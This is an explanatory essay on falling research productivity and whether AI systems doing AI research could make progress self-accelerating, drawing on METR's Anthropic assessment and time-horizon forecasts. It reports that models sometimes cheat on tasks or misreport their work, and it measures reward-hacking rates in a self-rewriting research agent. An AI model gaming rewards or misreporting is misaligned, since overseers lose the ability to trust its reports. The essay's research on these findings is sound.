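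Jones looked for these responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 of the technology categories he examined. Solo inventors also became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next, which suggests narrower expertise.

Patents do not record inventors' ages, so Jones found the ages of about 56,000 inventors by matching their names and postcodes to a public website of birth dates. Among those who first patented between ages 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The matched inventors were not a random sample, but adjusting for observable differences hardly changed the trend.

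The microprocessor illustrates the need for teams. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its architecture at Intel but did not know how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin did that, and by one account he was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

The average age at first patent was much the same across fields, although Jones had expected it to be higher in fields with more to learn. Inventors in those fields were more specialised and worked in larger teams. He attributes the similar ages to career choice, since few people would enter a field that demanded many more years of study for the same income.

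Later starts can account for only a small part of the fall in research productivity. If an inventor's career lasts 30 years, starting 0.66 years later each decade shortens it by about 2 per cent per decade, while American research productivity has been falling by about 5 per cent per year. Larger teams explain somewhat more. If the average patent was worth the same in 1999 as in 1975, the rise in team size cut output per inventor by about a quarter. Most of the decline must have other causes, such as narrower expertise or a shortage of easy ideas.

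*Against the Burden of Knowledge* objects that new theories can replace old knowledge instead of adding to it. Astronomers could improve on Copernicus without mastering the complicated system of circles that Ptolemy used to predict the planets' positions. This surely happens, and it may have kept the burden much lighter than it would otherwise be. But it does not explain why teams grew in every category of patent. To stop the burden from growing, replacement would have to outweigh the knowledge that researchers keep, and in Jones's data it did not.

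### Objections to the measure

Some critics doubt that falling research productivity means ideas are harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the choice of benchmark. Bloom and colleagues divide a percentage growth rate by the number of researchers, so research counts as harder whenever more people produce the same percentage gain. But the same percentage gain is larger in absolute terms when the technology is already better. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title.

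The benchmark matters a lot for chips. Measured by transistors added per researcher instead of percentage growth, research productivity rose more than 100,000-fold. The benchmark matters much less for corn, because yields only about doubled, and the bushels added per researcher still fell more than 20-fold. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues already count drugs and years of life instead of percentages. The objection is therefore strong for chips but does not weaken most of the other evidence. It also does not affect r, which compares doublings of the technology with doublings of effort.

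The count of researchers is also uncertain. For chips, the fall in research productivity ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold depending on which spending by the main firms is included, and using Intel alone gives 347-fold. Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so the 347-fold figure mostly reflects the company's own growth. For cotton, research productivity fell by 3.4 per cent a year if only seed research is counted, but rose by 1.3 per cent a year if research on pesticides and other crop protection is included.

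The output measures are also imperfect, because farm yields depend on weather, pests and farmers' choices, and drug counts give minor and major drugs equal weight. An OECD report reviews further evidence that progress in American agriculture has slowed by broader measures too, and that neither a changing climate nor more pests easily explains the slowdown.

Some of the decline may come from duplicated effort. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1, so if twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much, their method counts the shortfall as greater difficulty. They respond that the downward trend would remain even if they halved their figure for the growth of research effort. The distinction between duplication and difficulty matters less for forecasting, because only the ratio λ/β, which is r, can be estimated from steady growth.

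Klüppel and Knott (2022) disagree more fundamentally. They tested Jones's model on Bloom and colleagues' data and found no fishing out, but rather increasing returns from a larger stock of knowledge. They add that if ideas were running out, one would not expect inventions as important as the internet, GPS and smartphones to be so recent. This argument is weak because a society that spends far more on research can keep making important inventions even if each one takes more work. Their statistical result is a stronger challenge. If it is right, something else has to explain why a 23-fold rise in American research effort did not speed up growth.

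### How progress can accelerate while research gets harder

In Jones's equation, a technology's growth rate rises whenever λ times the growth rate of research effort exceeds β times the technology's own growth rate. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, a technology that improved by 10 per cent a year improves by only 5 per cent a year once it is four times as good, if the number of researchers stays the same. Twice as many researchers would restore the 10 per cent, and three times as many would raise it to 15 per cent. Research is twice as hard in all three cases, so whether progress slows depends on how much effort has grown.

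If research effort grows by 5 per cent a year, the technology's growth rate settles at r times 5 per cent, where r measures the returns to research. For progress to keep accelerating, firms would have to expand their research faster and faster, and they would eventually run out of money or people. A technology that supplies its own research effort avoids this particular limit if r is high enough.

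Research can also become more productive without more researchers. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives the examples of writing, printing and digital networks, which save people from repeating earlier work by preserving and sharing knowledge. He argues that progress accelerates when the gains from such changes outweigh the extra effort that further improvements require.

When machines take over part of the research, whether it is getting harder depends on whose work one counts. Sunehag notes that the total computation behind each improvement can rise while the human effort behind it falls. If human effort limits the pace, improvements will then arrive sooner despite the added computation.

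## AI systems as contributors to AI research

AI companies now use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones. A technology that did all its own research would accelerate if its returns to research, r, were above 1. AI models still do only part of the work, so whether AI progress accelerates also depends on how much they contribute and how quickly that contribution grows.

### From better models to more research

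A company that has trained a model to program well can run thousands of copies of it. The copies write code, test ideas and analyse results alongside the human staff, and some of their findings improve algorithmic efficiency. The company can then train a more capable model on the same hardware. If the new methods also reduce the computing power needed to run each copy, it can run more copies. Either way, it starts the next round with more research effort.

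The number of copies could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for OpenAI, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would be enough for 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The paper allows for an error of about tenfold in either direction. The estimate is for future systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

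Chips are the closest precedent for AI that contributes to AI research, because they run the software that engineers use to design better chips. Chan and colleagues see two differences between chips and AI. A better chip usually has to wait years for factories and data centres, while a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once. AI can also replace people in a growing share of research tasks, so each improvement speeds up more of the work than the last one did. The steam engine's feedback loop was weaker on both counts, because engines took more than a century to become cheaper to buy and did none of the design work.

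Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the stages in which AI takes on more of the company's development work. Until 2023 its staff wrote their own code. Chatbots then supplied short snippets, and from 2025 coding agents (programs that let a model act on a computer) edited whole files. Agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. The final stage, in which models build and train their successors, has not happened.

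Besides doing research directly, AI systems contribute to AI progress through slower feedback loops. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more hardware and data. They also add to the material that companies train on. Sunehag cites GitHub figures showing that people and coding agents made 7.38 billion changes on the code-hosting site in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Companies use selected code from such sites to train new models.

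### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three elasticities:

(returns to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability) > 1

They estimate two of the three and work out how large the other would have to be.

- For the returns to research, they compare growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1.
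- For the effect of efficiency on capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models trained with three times as much computation score about 7 points higher, and they assume that tripling efficiency does the same.
- For the effect of capability on research effort, they have almost no direct evidence.

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples, so that models gain 7 points. With returns to research of 1, research effort must also have tripled for the next tripling to take as long as the last. Effort roughly triples over 7 points if it rises by about 15 per cent with each point, which is where the 15 per cent threshold comes from.

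The observed figure of 9 per cent comes from comparing two Anthropic models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

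Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Engineers' productivity also overstates the gain in research as a whole, because research also needs hardware. However, the per-point figure is an average over 16 points of progress, and the latest points have probably added more than the first.

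The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. The last column shows the threshold each estimate would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 18% |
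| Initial training | 3-fold | 15% |
| Whole training process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 13% |
| Whole training process, higher estimate | 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the observed 9 per cent would already be above the threshold. But the 15 per cent threshold could equally be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold. If it grew fivefold while efficiency tripled, the threshold would rise to about 23 per cent. Comparing 9 with 15 per cent helps organise the question, but it isn't enough to determine whether AI is above or below the threshold.

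Treating better algorithms and more hardware as interchangeable is also a problem, because some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. If most recent gains came from such algorithms, better algorithms will bring little benefit unless companies keep adding hardware, and the feedback loop is weaker than estimated.

### If AI did all the research

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after full automation, when research effort would grow in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. They take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and measured research effort by the number of authors publishing in each. The central estimates are all above 1, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. But the 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so r could easily be below 1 in two of the three subfields.

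For their main calculation, Chan and colleagues average their estimates for the three subfields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency speeds up progress by a factor of 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for software improvements alone.

| Doublings so far | Length of the latest one (months) | Total time (months) | Total time without acceleration (months) |
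|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 27 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 40.5 |

After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. By then, AI would be only about two years ahead of where it would have been without acceleration. The lead would then grow very quickly if nothing slowed progress.

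The calculation ignores possible shortages of hardware or data and assumes that r stays constant. The estimates of r may also be too high, because they come from years when computing hardware was growing rapidly, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have been possible only because of bigger computers. The estimates also measure the efficiency of training, but the number of copies a company can run depends on the efficiency of running models, and nobody knows whether the two have similar returns.

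Other simplifications make the result too cautious. Most estimates of r leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training. The calculation also begins at today's pace, even though Chan and colleagues expect full automation to replace thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions.

The value of λ looks doubtful too. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, but Chan and colleagues themselves expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work, which would put λ below 1. If λ were 0.7 and r the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months and 17 doublings, instead of 17 months and 9 doublings. The extra doublings would make it much more likely that progress reaches a physical or computational limit first.

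### Hardware for experiments

Testing ideas in AI research takes a lot of hardware. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A million extra researchers sharing the same hardware might spend most of their time waiting for results, like Weitzman's inventors, who have more ideas than they can test.

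Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for hardware by looking at how AI companies responded when the relative prices of the two changed. Chan and colleagues summarise the result as ruling out a software-driven intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

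More efficient algorithms don't remove this bottleneck by themselves. They reduce the compute needed for experiments and for final training runs by the same proportion. If companies use the saved compute to train more capable models, and experiments have to scale up with those models, the hardware will support no more experiments than before.

The usual reply is that experiments need not keep pace. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better prediction methods would let them do more with the same hardware. But researchers who run only small tests can miss an idea that helps only at large scale. For example, the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, grows from fairly small to large as computation increases.

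An experiment could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams more people or more hardware and compare the results. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the hardware or both.

Companies are also adding hardware, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. This eases the bottleneck, but progress that depends on adding hardware is not self-sustaining. The growth in hardware could also slow. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

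### Data and practice tasks

Language models first learn from text, much of it from the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People can write more examples for models to copy, but this gets harder as the models become more capable than they are.

Companies have partly replaced such examples with practice. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training reinforces whatever worked. This suits mathematics and programming, where checking is quick and takes little computing power. It also suits much of AI research, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether the result improves. Models can also help design the practice tasks.

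In biology and many other fields, checking a result may require a slow and expensive experiment. Data is therefore more likely to make the acceleration uneven than to prevent it. Models could become much better at improving algorithms while improving slowly at work that is hard to check, which is the narrow acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' model.

### Tasks that resist automation

Even very fast AI systems would have to wait for people to finish the research tasks that AI could not do. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and the other 10 per cent took as long as before, research would be only ten times as fast. People often suggest that judging which questions are worth asking will be one of the tasks left to humans.

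Bottlenecks can also arise inside the algorithms. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very probably be better at improving some parts of training than others, so they expect growth spurts that fade as the less improved parts come to account for most of the computation.

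The tasks that people still do limit how much automation can speed up research, but the list of those tasks can keep getting shorter. If people's share of the work falls from 10 per cent to 5, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to twentyfold. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which automation of both software and hardware research can overcome this limit if it advances quickly enough. The model shows only that this is possible in principle. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how long they will remain so.

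### Long training runs

A large training run can take three months or more, no matter how many researchers are waiting for the model. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) works out how such delays limit the feedback loop in which AI systems help build better ones. Burtsev uses a ratio, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, that divides the boost a capability gain gives to later research by the rate at which research gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next generation of models, and if it is below 1, the gains die away.

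The loop can multiply a gain by this number only about once per development cycle, no matter how much research a company does or how many researchers it hires. If the number is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, an extra gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Shortening the cycle to three months would raise that maximum to about fivefold.

Companies can repeatedly improve an existing model with further training instead of starting from scratch, and they can use more efficient methods to reach the same capability with a shorter training run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

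Burtsev's model also separates the speed of progress from the strength of feedback. More staff and hardware can produce very fast progress while the feedback number stays below 1, and progress may look quite ordinary for some time after it rises above 1. A steep rise in test scores is therefore weak evidence on whether the loop sustains itself. Several companies that learn from each other can also form a self-amplifying system when none of them would be one alone.

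### What the laboratories report

Most of the direct evidence comes from AI companies describing their own work. Anthropic says the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* that the company's flotation prospectus puts the share of new code written by AI at more than 90 per cent. Anthropic also says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. These figures measure code output, which can grow without a proportional increase in discoveries.

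Anthropic also has a broader measure, the share of its research and development activities led by AI, which it says rose from about 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026) explains how the company got these numbers. One Claude agent identified about 15,000 activities from internal messages and documents, another investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a third rated AI's contribution on a six-level scale. In the 26 per cent, AI did most of the work while a person supervised. None of the activities was fully autonomous. Since Anthropic's own models made the ratings, the trend is probably more informative than the exact percentages.

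Models are also getting better at judging what to try next. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude models from 2025 chose the better next step in a research project about as often as the human researcher did. In April 2026, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, chose a better step than the researcher 64 per cent of the time.

The companies' tests also show clear weaknesses. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they often fail at complicated debugging. GPT-6 could not complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. Models also sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, so people have to check the work.

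Surveys of staff are the weakest of these sources. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions. Its own research had also shown that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

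### An outside look at Anthropic

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

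Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks working inside Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, hardware, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

In results published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

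Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggests the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. Overall, METR thinks the true figure could be near 1.3 or near 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80 per cent, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. So far AI has helped mainly as an assistant to human researchers. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. That is useful evidence about a doubling of pace, but experiments or training runs could still limit progress at five or ten times the old pace.

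Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR that, on average, they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were accurate, one might expect models to be improving much more than twice as fast. Some of the gap probably comes from people overestimating their gains. The rest may come from parts of research that faster staff cannot speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run.

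The 12-fold figure is twice what staff reported a few months earlier with another model, Claude Mythos 5. Five successive increases of 15 per cent make a doubling, so the latest gains exceed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the newer model scores less than about 5 points above Mythos 5. This is the best hint that the loop may be getting close to sustaining itself, but it depends on two self-reported numbers and on the difference between the models' scores, which Anthropic hasn't published.

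Anthropic also has a policy threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and says in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that assessment and has not seen the unredacted report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public August report "overall understates"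 the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to more than one interpretation. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and he promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

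Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the pace would keep rising without Anthropic adding staff and hardware. A twofold rise in pace does not establish this, and Anthropic cannot easily test it while growing so quickly.

### A research agent that rewrites its own code

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment at Weco AI, a company that makes a research agent. The agent is a program that directs a language model through a task by choosing which idea to try next, what the model should remember and how to check the result. The experiment changed only this program and kept the underlying language models fixed.

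The system worked in two loops. In the inner loop, a version of the agent tried to improve pieces of code, including programs for training models, solutions to programming puzzles and other AI agents. Every version had the same dollar budget, so none could do better just by spending more. In the outer loop, a second agent read the results and rewrote the first one's code. The researchers graded each version on data it could not see while working, and a rewrite replaced the current best version only if it scored higher.

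Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them became the new best version.

| | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade on the selection tasks | 0.703 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Rate of reward hacking | 55% | 32% | 39% |

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving the real goal. The researchers tested for it on a separate set of tasks, and the grades had never rewarded reducing it. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks, though an earlier version beat the final one on two of the four. Two repeats of the whole run also produced improvements, but with only two and four successful rewrites.

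The rewritten agent divided its effort among several approaches, whereas the original had kept refining whichever solution scored highest. It also gave the language model short summaries instead of the full history, which made prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Another addition, a new rule for choosing the final answer, made no difference in any of the runs that the researchers replayed.

Weco's human-built agent, the product of two years' work, did the rewriting throughout the main run, so the result does not mean that eight days of automated research can replace two years of human research. More importantly, the improved versions never took over the rewriting. The run kept its gains, but improvements did not come faster as it went on. The successful rewrites were numbers 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85.

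Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate "ignition test" of whether version 47 was better at the rewriting than the human-built agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for the human-built agent. Version 47 got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to conclude that version 47 was faster. They judged that it would be too expensive to do enough further runs to settle the question.

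## Forecasting AI progress from historical patterns

Forecasters of AI progress all assume that some past pattern will continue, but they choose very different ones. Some extend a list of milestones or a measured trend, some model AI speeding up its own research, and others expect AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did. Forecasts made in 2026 for when AI could do most expert work ranged from 2027 to around 2050.

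### Extrapolating from milestones

The American historian Henry Adams divided the history of thought into phases in a 1909 essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He supposed that each phase's length in years was the square root of the previous one's. A mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would therefore last about 17 years, and a final phase of about four years would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams acknowledged that the mechanical phase might last a century longer, which would move the end to about 2025.

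The rule could not have worked, because its answer depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60 months, so the electric phase would last five years instead of 17. Adams also noted in his autobiography that world coal output had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Ten more doublings would have multiplied output about a thousandfold by 2000, but it rose only about sixfold.

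The inventor Ray Kurzweil revived the idea in a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he forecast that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. In a 2005 book he plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis showed how long ago each event happened and the other showed the gap until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fell close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking towards the present. When critics said he had picked the events to fit, he plotted fifteen lists that other people had compiled and got much the same line.

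Poorer records of older events can produce this line without any acceleration. Suppose a compiler lists one event from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000, because older events are harder to find in the record. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so change seems to speed up tenfold at each step, even if equally important events happened at a constant rate. Someone who compiled a list the same way in AD 1000 would have found the acceleration reaching its peak then.

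More generally, suppose the chance that an event of age τ is listed is proportional to 1/τ. The typical gap between listed events of that age is then proportional to τ, which gives a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Using fifteen lists doesn't remove the problem, because all the compilers looked back from roughly the same date. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since growth in population and output did speed up, but the chart cannot show how much.

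Theodore Modis, a physicist who compiled one of the milestone lists Kurzweil used, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. He fitted an S-curve to his own milestones and concluded that the pace of change was near its peak, so later milestones would come further apart. His curve relies on the same kind of list as Kurzweil's, so it has the same weakness.

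Jonathan Huebner, another physicist, used a different list and found that the rate of innovation per person had declined. In a 2005 paper he took about 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600, and he expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

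Huebner's calculation measures innovations per person, while most claims about acceleration concern the total. A rate of seven per billion people per year means about four innovations a year in 1600 and about 45 in 2005, because the population had grown twelvefold. Historians also need time to recognise which recent inventions matter, so his list probably undercounts the last few decades. A list of milestones can exaggerate or understate recent progress, depending on who compiles it.

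Kurzweil's predictions for specific years are easier to judge. He graded his 1999 predictions for 2009 as 86 per cent correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated fewer than half of them as true, and more than half of his predictions for 2019 as clearly false. One of the 2019 predictions was that $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain. A graphics card that cost about $700 in 2020 could do about 30 trillion standard calculations a second, a few hundred times fewer per dollar than he predicted.

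Kurzweil's best-known prediction has held up better. He expected that by 2029 a computer would pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute text conversations picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's formal bet on the date requires much longer conversations, so it is still open. He based the date mainly on the falling price of computing, so a win would support trend extrapolation rather than the milestone chart.

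### Extrapolating measured trends

The most widely used trend in AI forecasting is METR's time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. They time people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run the model on the same tasks. They then fit a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length and find where it crosses 50 per cent. A horizon of 12 hours therefore refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them much faster.

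The horizons below are from Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last column gives the average doubling time since the model in the row above.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

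Forecasters project the trend by multiplying the latest horizon by 2^(t/d), where t is the time ahead and d is the doubling time. METR's figures from January 2026 give a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019, and 89 days for models since 2024. Several later estimates are about four months. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the table also includes projections from each end of that range.

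| Doubling time | One year on, from 12 hours | From 5.3 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 44 hours | 19 hours | 240 hours |
| 4 months | 96 hours | 42 hours | 528 hours |
| 89 days | 206 hours | 91 hours | 1,130 hours |

Even if we knew the doubling time exactly, the forecast would still be uncertain by a factor of twelve, because nobody knows where the trend stands now. The doubling time matters more over longer periods. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law. Gordon Moore first predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Over fifty years, that change lowers the projected growth by a factor of about 34 million.

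METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), presents new evaluations of public models and allows an early check on these projections. Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Astra came out about seven months after Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the projected horizon at Astra's release is about 25 hours if the doubling time is 196 days, about 40 if it is four months, and about 62 if it is 89 days. A working week fits the middle projection, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and "about a week" is imprecise.

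Experienced forecasters had expected slower progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made in January 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Her median forecast for the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised her estimate a little in case progress had sped up. By March she thought her forecast was much too low. A week-long horizon in November would be near the top of her range with a month of the year left.

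### The limits of the measurements

METR can measure a model's time horizon accurately only if the model solves some of METR's tasks and fails at harder ones. METR's progress report of February 2026 notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks longer than that from 14 to 31 and re-estimated 14 models. Even so, its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, later described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. People's times on the longest tasks are also more often estimates than measurements, because measuring them is so expensive. Having two people each attempt 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

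Because of this uncertainty, the apparent speed-up may not be real. The doubling time since GPT-5 was over seven months, which would mean no acceleration, if Claude Opus 4.6 was really at the bottom of its range, and about six weeks if it was at the top. Timothy Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Changes to the tasks also change the figures. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, but the January update raised it to 5 hours and 20 minutes.

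The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each test is, without depending on timing people, so models that took different tests can go on one scale. Its developers fixed the scale by setting two older models at 130 and 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Two later models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places.

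The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. At those rates, the best score would reach about 180 to 182 one year after Astra.

Interpreting a score of 180 requires converting points into another measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means one every 3.7 months. These rates agree well with METR's trend, but they don't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

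Naam mainly argues that neither chart describes real work. He calculates from company data that AI completes 80 per cent of actual research tasks at OpenAI only if they take a person about 16 minutes or less. At Google, the limit is about nine minutes. Horizons inferred from the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, had already objected that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes work difficult. In these tasks, a program scores every answer, nothing depends on other people or agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR acknowledged these differences in its original paper. Witkin also considers the group of people METR timed too small and unrepresentative.

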